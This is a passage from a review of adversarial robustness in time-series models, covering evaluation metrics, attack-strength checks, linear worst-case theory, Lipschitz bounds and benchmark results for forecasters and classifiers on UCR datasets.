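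The exponential makes different degrees of severe damage hard to distinguish. The PRS is 0.37 when the error doubles, 0.02 when it grows fivefold and 0.0001 when it grows tenfold. A table rounded to two decimal places would show 0.00 for both a tenfold and a hundredfold increase.

### Small clean errors and misleading averages

If an attack raises one model's error from 0.1 to 0.4 and another's from 1.0 to 1.5, the relative degradation is 300% for the first and 50% for the second, yet the first is still far more accurate under attack. This ratio measures how much a model worsens relative to its normal performance, but someone choosing between models also needs to know how large the errors will be. The PRS has the same limitation because it depends on the same ratio.

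TimesFM, one of the pretrained forecasters that Zhang and colleagues attacked, had a RED of 30.28 on US birth counts and 14.59 on a cloud-computing dataset. Its clean errors were 0.02 and 0.91 of the average level of the series, so its errors under attack were roughly 0.6 and 14 times that level. The cloud-computing dataset therefore had about half the RED but more than 20 times the absolute error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a low clean error can exaggerate an attack's effect, and they also plot absolute errors. Reporting the clean and attacked errors alongside the ratio solves the problem, as long as the units are stated.

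The result also depends on whether scores are calculated before or after averaging. Suppose an attack raises the error of one forecast from 1 to 2 and lowers another's from 2 to 1. The average error is unchanged, but the average relative degradation is 25%, because the changes are +100% and −50%. The average PRS is 0.68, because the cap at 1 means the improved forecast scores no higher than an unchanged one would. Heinrich and colleagues calculate their scores for each forecast before averaging, which explains how random noise could leave one model's average error almost unchanged and still give it a PRS of 0.93.

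An average over budgets doesn't show how degradation changes with the budget. If a model's relative degradation is 0, 0, 0 and 4 at four increasing budgets, the average is 1, the same as for a model with a degradation of 1 at every budget. But the first model is unaffected by an attacker limited to the three smaller budgets. Zhang and colleagues average their main results over 16 budgets, so those results don't show whether a model degrades at every budget or only at the largest ones.

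### Larger budgets cannot do less damage

Every perturbation that is allowed at ε = 0.1 is also allowed at ε = 0.2. An attacker with the larger budget can always reuse the best perturbation from the smaller one, so

if ε₁ < ε₂, then max L(f(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε₁ is at most max L(f(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε₂

The true worst-case loss can't fall as the budget grows, and the true robust accuracy can't rise. This gives researchers a simple test of their attack, often called a monotonicity check. If a study reports 30% accuracy at ε = 0.10 and 45% at ε = 0.20, the second figure is too high, because the true robust accuracy at ε = 0.20 must be 30% or lower. Carrying successful perturbations forward to larger budgets would remove the rise, but the attack might still be too weak at every budget.

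FGSM can easily fail this check because it always moves by the full budget. Suppose a classifier gives the wrong label only when a value rises by between 0.08 and 0.12. FGSM causes the error at ε = 0.10 but overshoots that range at ε = 0.20. PGD can stop anywhere within the budget, but only if its steps reach far enough. Ten steps of 0.01 from the clean series can't move any value by more than 0.1, so the attack would give the same result at every budget above 0.1, and accuracy would appear to have stopped falling.

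To avoid this, Heinrich and colleagues took 100 steps, each a fiftieth of the budget, which was enough to cover the budget twice. They chose the number of steps so that doubling it did not make the attack more successful. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that which of two image classifiers looked more robust could depend on the number of attack steps as well as on the budget.

The measured loss also depends on the software used to run the attack. Cinà and colleagues score an attack by how close its accuracy curve comes to the lowest curve that a large collection of attacks produces together. On CIFAR-10, one software library's version of APGD, an automated form of PGD, scored 90.9%, while another library's version scored 26%. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function.

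In targeted attacks too, a larger budget can't increase the smallest achievable distance from the target. Zhang and colleagues report that large budgets sometimes moved forecasts further from the target and attribute this to oversteering. A better search would have kept the perturbation that gave the closer forecast. Some of their targeted attacks have a negative RED, as low as −6.16, which means that the forecast ended up much further from the target than before the attack. Leaving the input unchanged would have given a RED of zero. A mismatch between the loss that the attack minimises and the error that RED measures could explain a slightly negative value, but is unlikely to explain −6.16.

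Some untargeted attacks try to move the forecast as far as possible from the clean forecast rather than from the true values. A larger budget can't reduce the greatest achievable distance from the clean forecast, but it can reduce the error against the true values. A small dip in that error as the budget grows therefore doesn't prove that the attack is weak.

### Hidden gradients

Gradient attacks such as PGD work only if the loss responds to small changes in the input. If a model rounds its inputs, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The model then looks robust even though a larger change might ruin its output. Two of the forecasters that Zhang and colleagues tested, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, convert values into discrete categories, so the researchers used only query-based attacks on them. The results for these two models are therefore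 not comparable with the PGD results for the others.

Gradients can also vanish by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examined ballot-image classifiers that often gave one class a probability of exactly 1. Because of limited numerical precision, this produced zero gradients in two of the models. In a third, the results of the APGD attack did not steadily rise or fall as ε increased. A modified loss function fixed the problem.

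The best-known survey of such failures is by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on hidden gradients. With attacks designed to work around the problem, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. They list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
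- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its size fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds successful perturbations that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The forecaster TimeMoE, mentioned earlier, shows the second sign, so its PGD results understate its worst-case error.

A model can have hidden gradients without showing any of these signs, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) demonstrated with a counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise describes the items on its own, longer checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. When the gradient is zero, PGD stays where it is, so doubling the number of steps doesn't help. Combining many attacks doesn't help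 either if they all use gradients, a limitation that Scionis and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. Query-based attacks can expose some of these failures, but a lower limit on robust accuracy requires a certified radius, which is a perturbation size below which a classifier's answer provably can't change.

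## How should error grow with perturbation size in theory?

For a linear forecaster, a short formula gives the worst perturbation exactly, without a search. The same formula approximates it for a neural network when the perturbation is small.

### The exact answer for linear forecasters

A linear forecaster multiplies each past value xᵢ by a fixed coefficient βᵢ and adds up the results. Let e be its clean error, meaning the forecast minus the true value. A perturbation δ shifts the forecast by Σ βᵢδᵢ, so the error becomes

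e + Σ βᵢδᵢ

Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, so no term βᵢδᵢ can be larger in size than ε|βᵢ|. The attacker can reach this limit at every time step at once by setting δᵢ = ε · sign(e) · sign(βᵢ), which makes every term push the forecast further from the truth. With ‖β‖₁ for the sum of the absolute coefficients, the worst absolute error is

|e| + ε‖β‖₁

and the worst squared error is

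(|e| + ε‖β‖₁)² = e² + 2ε|e|‖β‖₁ + ε²‖β‖₁²

The absolute error therefore grows linearly with ε. The squared error has one term proportional to ε and another proportional to ε², and the ε² term is larger once ε exceeds 2|e|/‖β‖₁. Averaging over many forecasts replaces e² with the clean MSE and |e| with the clean MAE.

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove this result for a family of norms that includes L∞ and L2. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, state it for any norm. The general formula replaces ‖β‖₁ with the dual norm, which is the largest shift that a perturbation of size 1 can cause:

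‖β‖\* = max Σ βᵢδᵢ over ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

The dual norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients for an L∞ budget and their Euclidean length, ‖β‖₂, for an L2 budget. By the same reasoning, if an attacker may change only k time steps by up to ε each, as in the two-part budget of Zhang and colleagues, the largest shift is ε times the sum of the k largest absolute coefficients.

### An autoregressive example

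An autoregressive model forecasts a series from its own recent values. For example, a model might predict the next value as 1.6 times the latest value minus 0.8 times the one before, with a clean error of 0.1. The absolute values of the coefficients sum to 2.4, so at ε = 0.1 the worst error is 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 0.34. The squared error rises about 11.6-fold, from 0.01 to 0.1156.

Independent random noise with a standard deviation of ε gives an expected squared error of e² + ε²‖β‖₂². The term proportional to ε averages to zero because the noise is as likely to move the prediction toward the true value as away from it. With ‖β‖₂² = 2.56 + 0.64 = 3.2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the expected squared error 4.2-fold, from 0.01 to 0.042.

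An attacker who doesn't know the true value can still shift the forecast by the full ε‖β‖₁, but must guess the direction. If they guess correctly half the time, the linear term also averages out, and the expected squared error is e² + ε²‖β‖₁². The table gives squared errors as multiples of the clean value.

| ε | Worst absolute error | Squared error, worst case | Squared error, direction guessed | Squared error, random noise |
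|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.124 | 1.54 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 33.6 | 24.0 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 169 | 145 | 81 |

The worst-case attack adds the most error relative to noise when the perturbation budget ε is small. At ε = 0.01, it adds 17 times as much squared error as noise, but at ε = 0.5 it adds only about twice as much.

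The example assumes every forecast has the same clean error. *Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) uses a version of the formula for normally distributed data, where the MAE is about 80% of the RMSE. With a clean RMSE of 0.1, this version gives a 10.6-fold rise in MSE at ε = 0.1, compared with 11.6-fold when all the clean errors are equal.

These multiples, like any ratio to the clean error, depend heavily on the size of that error. The same budget of 0.1 multiplies the squared error by 625 if the clean error is 0.01, but by only 2.2 if it is 0.5.

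Clean error is also a poor predictor of sensitivity. If a series changes slowly, a forecaster that repeats the latest value gives nearly the same predictions as one that takes three times the latest value minus twice the one before. At ε = 0.1, an attacker can shift the first forecaster's prediction by up to 0.1 and the second's by up to 0.5.

The effect of a targeted attack levels off even in a linear model. If the target is 0.36 away from the clean forecast, the attacker can reach it with a budget of 0.36 / 2.4 = 0.15, and a larger budget has no further benefit.

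### From coefficients to gradients

Close to a given input, a neural forecaster behaves roughly like a linear model whose coefficients are the gradient g of the forecast with respect to that input. Under a small L∞ budget ε, the worst absolute error is approximately |e| + ε‖g‖₁, where e is the error on the unperturbed input. The gradient changes from one lookback window to the next, so the same model can be much more fragile on some windows than on others.

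*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the equivalent rule for a loss, which is that a small attack raises it by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. For squared error, this is less accurate than approximating the forecast and then squaring the resulting error. In the autoregressive example at ε = 0.1, the rule predicts a rise of 0.048, but the true rise is 0.1056.

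*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) measures how far a loss departs from its linear approximation ℓ(x) + δ · ∇ℓ(x). The measure, γ, is the largest gap between the two for any perturbation δ within the budget ε, so the loss can rise by at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* + γ. In the example, γ is 0.0576, which is exactly the part of the increase that the linear approximation leaves out.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether gradients explain real vulnerability by training convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several regularisation methods and strengths. Networks with larger average gradients were more vulnerable, and the relationship was almost the same for every method. Continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum could improve test accuracy, but it greatly increased both the gradients and the vulnerability.

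However, their attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, or about 0.025 standard deviations. Some forecasting studies allow changes of up to one standard deviation, 40 times as much. The image results are good evidence of how steeply the curve starts but provide little evidence of its shape at perturbations that large.

### Where the linear approximation fails

If the loss curves upwards, a perturbation smaller than the linear estimate is enough to change a classifier's answer. Suppose the answer changes once the loss has risen by 0.1, and the loss initially rises by 1 per unit of perturbation. The linear estimate of the minimum perturbation is then 0.1. With a second derivative of 10 in the same direction, the loss rises by r + 5r² for a perturbation of size r, and the answer changes at r = 0.073. With a second derivative of 100, it changes at r = 0.036. *Robustness via curvature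 regularization, and vice versa* (2018) derives upper and lower bounds on the minimum perturbation that also shrink as the gradient or the curvature grows.

Saturation can make error grow more slowly as perturbations get larger. Many recurrent networks pass values through the tanh function, which is steepest at zero and almost flat for large inputs. Moving an input from 0 to 2 changes tanh by 0.96, less than half the change of 2 expected from the slope at zero. But saturation can also make the local slope a severe underestimate of a large perturbation's effect. Moving an input from 3 to 1 changes tanh by 0.23, while an estimate based on the slope at 3 gives only 0.02.

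Clipping has a similar effect. If software caps readings at 1, an attacker can raise a reading of 0.95 by at most 0.05, however large the budget.

Many forecasting models also normalise each window by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then reverse these steps on the output. Adding the same amount to every value therefore leaves the network's input unchanged and moves the forecast by exactly that amount. In a window with a standard deviation of 0.2, changing one reading by 0.1 changes the network's input by roughly 0.5, so non-linear effects appear at smaller perturbations.

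Normalisation also limits how extreme the network's input can become. In a window of 96 values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, no value can be further from zero than √95, or about 9.7. This can make a classifier's response level off, but a forecaster's output can keep growing because the last step multiplies the network's output by the standard deviation of the perturbed window.

### What a Lipschitz constant bounds

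The gradient describes a model near one input. A Lipschitz constant L limits its sensitivity everywhere:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for every x and δ

A forecast's error under attack therefore can't exceed its clean error plus Lε, in matching norms. This bound is a straight line when plotted against the budget. For a linear forecaster with one output, the smallest valid L is the dual norm of the coefficients, and with that L the worst-case error equals the bound at every budget.

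For classifiers, the Lipschitz constant gives a lower limit on the size of a perturbation that can change the predicted class. If the correct class leads the next by 0.6 points, and the lead can change by at most 3 points per unit of perturbation, no perturbation smaller than 0.2 can change the prediction. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses its bounds on the constant in this way to certify classifiers trained for robustness.

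Finding the smallest valid L for a neural network is hard, so researchers calculate an upper bound, and some bounds are much tighter than others. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, trained 100 recurrent networks to predict water levels in a simulated system of three tanks. For a single time step, their certified bound was less than 1% above the greatest sensitivity that a gradient search found. The gap grew to about 30% for sequences approaching 100 steps. Sampling ten million random pairs of inputs gave a much lower estimate of sensitivity, which could make the networks look safer than they are. They had trained the networks to be stable, and without stability L can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer.

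*A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (Humphries and Midgley, 2026) studies models related to Mamba, an architecture that summarises the series so far in an internal state. Each component of the state is a weighted average of its previous value and a new value computed from the input, and the input also determines a timescale that sets the weights. If the new values are the same in two runs and never exceed M in size, and the timescales differ by at most a factor of e^ρ, then the two states differ by at most 2M(e^ρ − 1), however long the series is. With M = 1, this limit is 0.21 for ρ = 0.1 and 1.30 for ρ = 0.5. The limit rises almost linearly at first, then levels off because the difference can never exceed 2M.

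Humphries and Midgley extended the bound to whole blocks of two small models trained on financial order data, where it was more than 100,000 times the largest change that gradient attacks produced. The true worst case lies between the two figures. The bound still rules out unlimited growth, but it is too loose to predict the loss of accuracy at a particular perturbation budget.

### When forecasts become inputs

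Some forecasters predict only the next step, add the prediction to their own input and repeat. Others feed back several steps at a time, as *Reviving Error Correction in Modern Deep Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) describes. In both cases, an error in one prediction affects the next.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, analyse this process for forecasters built on large language models. If each round multiplies the existing error by at most a and adds at most γ of new error, an initial error Δ₀ grows after H rounds to at most

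aᴴ|Δ₀| + γ(aᴴ − 1)/(a − 1)

An attack that shifts the first prediction increases the first term. With a = 1.05, an initial shift of 0.1 can grow to 0.32 after 24 rounds and 10.8 after 96. With a = 0.95, it shrinks to 0.03 after 24 rounds and 0.0007 after 96. Anand and Pappas find similar exponential growth in their error bounds for state-space forecasters with unstable dynamics.

This upper limit can be far too high. The autoregressive model above can turn an input change of 0.1 into a shift of 0.24, which suggests a = 2.4 and a limit of about four million after 20 steps. The model's largest possible shifts over the first five steps are actually 0.24, 0.30, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.13, and the largest possible shift at step 20 is 0.01. The limit ignores that the model's positive and negative coefficients make successive effects partly cancel.

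A direct forecaster avoids this feedback by producing the whole horizon at once. *LeapTS* (2026) compares error bounds for the two designs, but it assumes the direct forecaster starts from correct inputs. An attacker who perturbs the lookback window can still shift every step of a direct forecast.

Errors can also accumulate without feedback. Some models predict the change at each step and add the changes to the last observed value. If an attack shifts every predicted change by 0.005, the forecast is off by 0.005 × 336 = 1.68 after 336 steps. Yang (2026), in *Leaky-integrator reconstruction*, observed this kind of accumulation in unattacked forecasts. At a horizon of 336 steps, seven neural architectures had average errors of 1.6 to 3.8 standard deviations, against 0.80 for a stable linear model. Removing the feedback by giving three of the architectures the true past at every step did not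 reduce their average error, which was 2.3, compared with 1.8 when they used their own predictions.

### Why a classifier's accuracy can suddenly collapse

A forecast error can grow with any perturbation, however small, but a classifier's answer stays the same until the perturbation crosses a threshold. Consider a linear classifier with two classes, which computes a score Σ wᵢxᵢ + b and chooses the class by its sign. An L∞ attack can move the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the minimum perturbation is

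|score| / ‖w‖₁

If the score is 4 and ‖w‖₁ is 40, the predicted class changes at ε = 0.1. If the score is the log-odds of the correct class, the probability of that class falls from 98% on clean data to 88% at ε = 0.05 and 60% at ε = 0.09. The cross-entropy loss rises from 0.02 to 0.13 and then 0.51, while the accuracy on this series doesn't change.

The accuracy curve for a whole test set depends on how the minimum perturbations are distributed. The table compares two classifiers that each have 95% clean accuracy and a median minimum perturbation of 0.10 among the series they classify correctly. The first classifier's minimum perturbations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, while the second's are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.20.

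| ε | Robust accuracy, clustered | Robust accuracy, evenly spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 71% |
| 0.08 | 93% | 57% |
| 0.10 | 48% | 48% |
| 0.12 | 2% | 38% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 24% |

The first classifier seems almost immune at ε = 0.08 and useless at ε = 0.12 because most of the series have thresholds between those budgets. The boundary shift that Risse and colleagues suspect in models trained for one budget could create such a cluster of thresholds.

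A rise in the loss is an unreliable measure of lost accuracy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that multiplying all of a network's weights by a constant changes the cross-entropy, and with it the apparent damage from an attack, without changing the network's decisions.

### Do longer inputs make models more vulnerable?

Goodfellow and colleagues estimate that the effect of an L∞ attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs n, assuming the average weight stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, typically proportional to 1/√n, to keep the signal at a steady strength. An attack that moves all n inputs by ε then shifts the output by about ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n, so going from 24 inputs to 96 doubles the shift instead of quadrupling it.

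They prove that the same growth holds for a broad class of deep networks at the start of training. The proof assumes independent random weights with an average of zero, ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and connections that treat all inputs alike. It doesn't cover networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. The assumption of random weights also stops holding once the network is trained.

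Their experiments suggest that the pattern can persist after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a network at each size. The gradients still grew with the square root of the number of inputs, although the larger images contained no new information. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it.

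Whether the error grows with input length depends on how a model distributes its weights. The table shows the largest forecast shift per unit of perturbation budget for three linear forecasters.

| Coefficients | L∞, 24 steps | L∞, 96 steps | L2, 24 steps | L2, 96 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and −0.8 on the latest two values, 0 elsewhere | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 1/n on every value (the average) | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
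| 1/√n on every value, with mixed signs | 4.9 | 9.8 | 1 | 1 |

A longer lookback window makes only the third model more vulnerable to L∞ attacks, and it makes none of the models more vulnerable under a fixed L2 budget. But if the L2 budget grows with √n to keep its relative size constant, the third model's shift also grows with √n. Similarly, Dohmatob and Scetbon count an attack as small only if its budget is much smaller than the typical norm of an input, which is about √n in L2 for independent standardised values.

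Whether adversarial error grows with the number of inputs can depend on the units of the perturbation budget. Ribeiro and Schön describe a model that combines m weak signals of the same quantity. As m grows, its clean MSE falls as 1/m, while its error under a fixed L∞ budget grows without limit. However, each signal in their example shrinks as m grows, to keep the input vector's Euclidean norm constant, so the fixed budget becomes larger relative to every signal. If the budget were set in standardised units, the largest shift an attack could cause in the prediction would not depend on m.

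In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested the effect of image size on photographs reduced to between 64 and 400 pixels per side. They used L2 attacks and recorded the distortion needed to fool a classifier on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. For one adversarially trained network on photographs of seeds, the root-mean-square change needed per pixel value fell from 0.026 at the smallest size to 0.005 at the largest, so the larger images were much more fragile by this measure. The total perturbation needed, measured by L2 length, was about the same at both sizes (2.9 and 3.2).

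The cause of adversarial examples remains uncertain. In one group of theories, they result from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where most points lie close to the boundary of any sufficiently large region. These theories assume that each class of data is spread smoothly through the space. But Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that real image classes occupy a tiny share of that space, and that the share shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. With their estimates, one of the main theorems gives only a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which is uninformative because probabilities are never negative. Their study leaves open whether the data or the networks are responsible.

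A time-series model can have more inputs because its lookback window is longer or its measurements are more frequent. Replacing hourly readings with 15-minute ones mostly adds values that resemble their neighbours, much like copying pixels. Extending the window adds older values, which may have little effect on the forecast. The contrast between the two wind power models and the resistance of some short series to attack both fit the argument about dimension, but in neither case is the number of inputs the only difference.

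## How quickly do classifiers lose accuracy as perturbations grow?

An undefended classifier can lose most of its accuracy when perturbations reach a tenth of a standard deviation, but the loss varies greatly between datasets. Most studies test only one maximum perturbation size, so full curves of accuracy against perturbation size are scarce.

### The first large benchmark

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained a residual network (ResNet), a convolutional network with connections that skip layers, on each of 85 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard collection of single-channel series. They then attacked the test series with FGSM and BIM at an L∞ budget of 0.1. Nearly all series in that version of the archive are standardised, so the attacks could change each value by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation.

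Ismail Fawaz and colleagues report that FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. These are percentage points, according to the accuracies they published with their code. The table gives the averages, along with those for a second network (FCN) that they tested on the same perturbed series.

| | Clean | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, attacked directly | 83.2% | 40.0% | 27.3% |
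| FCN, tested on ResNet's perturbed series | 81.4% | 43.2% | 38.5% |

ResNet lost 52% of its clean accuracy under FGSM and 67% under BIM. The published accuracies give a reduction of 55.89 points under BIM, so the figure of 56.89 probably contains a wrong digit.

Few datasets had accuracy close to the average. Under BIM, accuracy was below 20% on 46 datasets and above 70% on eight, and the median was 16.2%.

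Even these figures understate the damage, because the attacks pushed each series away from the label the network had given it, not from the true label. If the network's label was wrong and there are only two classes, a successful attack corrects it. On seven two-class datasets, accuracy under BIM is exactly 100% minus the clean accuracy, which is what would happen if the attack changed every predicted label. On one of them, Wine, accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 38.9%, but robust accuracy was probably zero, because it doesn't count a series as correct if the network mislabels it without an attack.

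The same effect probably explains why accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction rose under attack, from only 30.1% to 46.7% with FGSM and 34.6% with BIM.

BIM also missed some of the damage that was possible within the budget. On four datasets it left accuracy higher than FGSM did.

### Transfer to a second network

The FCN is a fully convolutional network without ResNet's skip connections. Perturbations made for ResNet reduced the FCN's accuracy by 38.2 points with FGSM and 42.8 points with BIM. These drops were 88% and 77% as large as those the same perturbations caused in ResNet.

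BIM lowered ResNet's accuracy by almost 13 points more than FGSM did, but the FCN's by less than five points more. BIM's later steps apparently exploit details of ResNet that the FCN doesn't share. The difference is especially large on wafer, a dataset of sensor readings from semiconductor manufacturing, where BIM cut ResNet's accuracy from 99.8% to 7.3% but the FCN's only from 99.7% to 81.2%.

A real attacker might be less effective than these averages suggest, because the substitute and target networks learned from the same training series. An attacker who has to collect separate data may build a substitute that resembles the target less.

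### FordA and ItalyPowerDemand

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues plotted accuracy against ε for two datasets. One of them, FordA, contains series of 500 engine-noise measurements, which the network classifies by whether a certain fault is present. At ε = 0.1, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 33.9% under FGSM and 21.6% under BIM. At larger ε, BIM reduced accuracy almost to zero, but FGSM stopped fooling the network. Since accuracy under the strongest possible attack can't rise as ε grows, FGSM must have missed perturbations that would have worked, probably because its single long step overshot.

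ItalyPowerDemand has only 24 values per series, and the task is to tell winter months from summer months. At ε = 0.1, accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 92.5% under FGSM and 91.6% under BIM. Both attacks needed an ε of at least 0.3 to fool the network on the researchers' example series.

Length could account for a difference of this size. If a network's sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of inputs, as the theory predicts for some networks, an attack on a 24-step series needs a perturbation budget √(500/24) ≈ 4.6 times as large as an attack on a 500-step series. But engine noise and electricity demand differ in many other ways.

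### Why do some datasets resist attack?

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest two reasons attacks fail on some datasets. Half of the simulated datasets in the archive are among the six hardest to attack, perhaps because people designed them around patterns that a tiny perturbation can't hide. Short series also seem harder to attack, since the attacker has fewer values to change. Their published accuracies make it possible to test both ideas.

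| Dataset | Steps | Simulated? | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under BIM, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ItalyPowerDemand | 24 | No | 95.9% | 91.6% |
| synthetic_control | 60 | Yes | 100% | 94.0% |
| SonyAIBORobotSurface | 70 | No | 96.8% | 82.2% |
| TwoLeadECG | 82 | No | 100% | 0.4% |
| CBF | 128 | Yes | 98.9% | 84.8% |
| Two_Patterns | 128 | Yes | 100% | 96.7% |
| ChlorineConcentration | 166 | Yes | 83.5% | 11.8% |
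| ShapeletSim | 500 | Yes | 100% | 36.1% |
| LargeKitchenAppliances | 720 | No | 90.4% | 65.3% |
| SmallKitchenAppliances | 720 | No | 78.9% | 21.9% |
| MALLAT | 1,024 | Yes | 96.6% | 4.6% |

Three of the six simulated datasets lost 14 points of accuracy or less, but the other three lost between 64 and 92, more than the average for the whole archive. Simulation is therefore a poor explanation for why some datasets resist attack. The three resistant datasets also have the shortest series of the six, so length might be the reason.

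Series length predicts the loss better, but only for the very shortest series. Classifiers lost less than 15 points on each of the four datasets with 24 to 70 steps. But they lost 65 points on average on ten datasets of finger-bone outlines, with 80 steps each, and almost all accuracy on TwoLeadECG, with 82. Ten extra steps can't explain such a large difference. The two kitchen datasets have the same length and similar content, yet the loss was 25 points on one and 57 on the other.

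The distance between classes may matter more. The four classes of Two_Patterns differ in the order of large upward and downward jumps, which a change of 0.1 can't hide. In ChlorineConcentration, Belkhouja and Doppa found series from different classes within 0.3 of each other in L2 distance. Changing each of the 166 steps by up to 0.1 can move a series by 1.29, over four times that distance, so some of the perturbations may have moved a series into another class.

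However, well-separated classes do not guarantee a robust classifier, because a network can rely on small details even when larger differences are available. The accuracies alone don't show whether that happened on TwoLeadECG.

### Newer convolutional networks and transformers

Many later studies kept the perturbation budget of 0.1. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) used it to test InceptionTime, an ensemble of convolutional networks, on the 128 datasets of the enlarged UCR archive. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 48.6% under FGSM, 45.3% under BIM and 43.7% under PGD. The accuracy of a ResNet18 on a subset of the datasets fell from 80.7% to about 50% under all three attacks.

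InceptionTime kept much more accuracy under BIM than the 2019 ResNet did, but it may not be more robust, because the attack may have stalled. BIM lowered accuracy by only three points more than FGSM did, compared with almost 13 in the earlier study, even though Han's attack took 1,000 steps of 0.0005, enough to cross the budget five times. Another possible reason is that some of the 43 datasets added to the archive in 2018 are in raw units, where a change of 0.1 can be negligible unless the researcher rescales the data first.

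In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) compared three classifiers at budgets between 0.3 and 0.4 on normalised data: an LSTM, a residual convolutional network (ResCNN), and PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments. They attacked each with FGSM, a ten-step BIM, and a learned attack in which a separate network generates the perturbations. That network needs the classifier's gradients during training but not during the attack. The table shows the share of series whose predicted label changed, using the better of two versions of the learned attack.

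| Dataset | Classifier | FGSM | BIM | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons (144 steps) | LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 67.4% |
| | PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| | ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint (150 steps) | LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 77.3% |
| | PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 90.7% |
| | ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% |
| Strawberry (235 steps) | LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% |
| | PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% |
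| | ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% |

ResCNN is the most fragile classifier on all three datasets under the most successful attack in each row, though under FGSM alone it would look like the most robust on GunPoint and Strawberry. FGSM probably overshot, as it did on FordA. At a budget of only 0.1, FGSM had cut the 2019 ResNet's accuracy on GunPoint from 99.3% to 31.3%.

The LSTM was the most resistant classifier on GunPoint and Strawberry and tied with PatchTST on PowerCons, but its advantage may partly reflect weak attacks. On PowerCons, BIM changed only 11.3% of the LSTM's labels, fewer than FGSM, while the learned attack changed 67.4%. Testing with only gradient attacks would have greatly overestimated the LSTM's robustness on that dataset.

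### Pretrained classifiers

Some classifiers learn to summarise series without labels, and a simpler model then assigns classes from the summaries. In the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, Kroll (2025) tested three such models on the 128 UCR datasets at an L∞ budget of 0.1. TS2Vec was the most robust, losing at most 8% under any of five attacks. TS-TCC was moderately robust, and Series2Vec was vulnerable, especially to a single perturbation applied to every series.

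Kroll attributes TS2Vec's result to its training, which compares summaries at individual time steps and at several timescales. The result is striking because InceptionTime lost 39 points under PGD at the same nominal budget in Han's tests. But three of the five attacks use the model's own gradients, which can be uninformative. The other two are a transfer attack and a gradient-free search for one perturbation that works on many series. Both are usually weaker than an attack tailored to each series and model, so they might also miss a weakness that the gradient attacks missed. A query-based attack on each series would be a better test.

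### Multivariate data and black-box attacks

There is little evidence on how accuracy changes with the perturbation budget for series with several channels. *ReLATE+* (Kocal, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) attacked 14 neural classifiers on six datasets with 3 to 24 channels, but it used a budget of 0.1 for every attack with an adjustable strength.

They also built a detector for perturbed series. On NATOPS, a dataset of gestures, it flagged every series perturbed by FGSM but only 15.6% of those perturbed by DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. This suggests that many of the gestures can be misclassified with perturbations well below 0.1.

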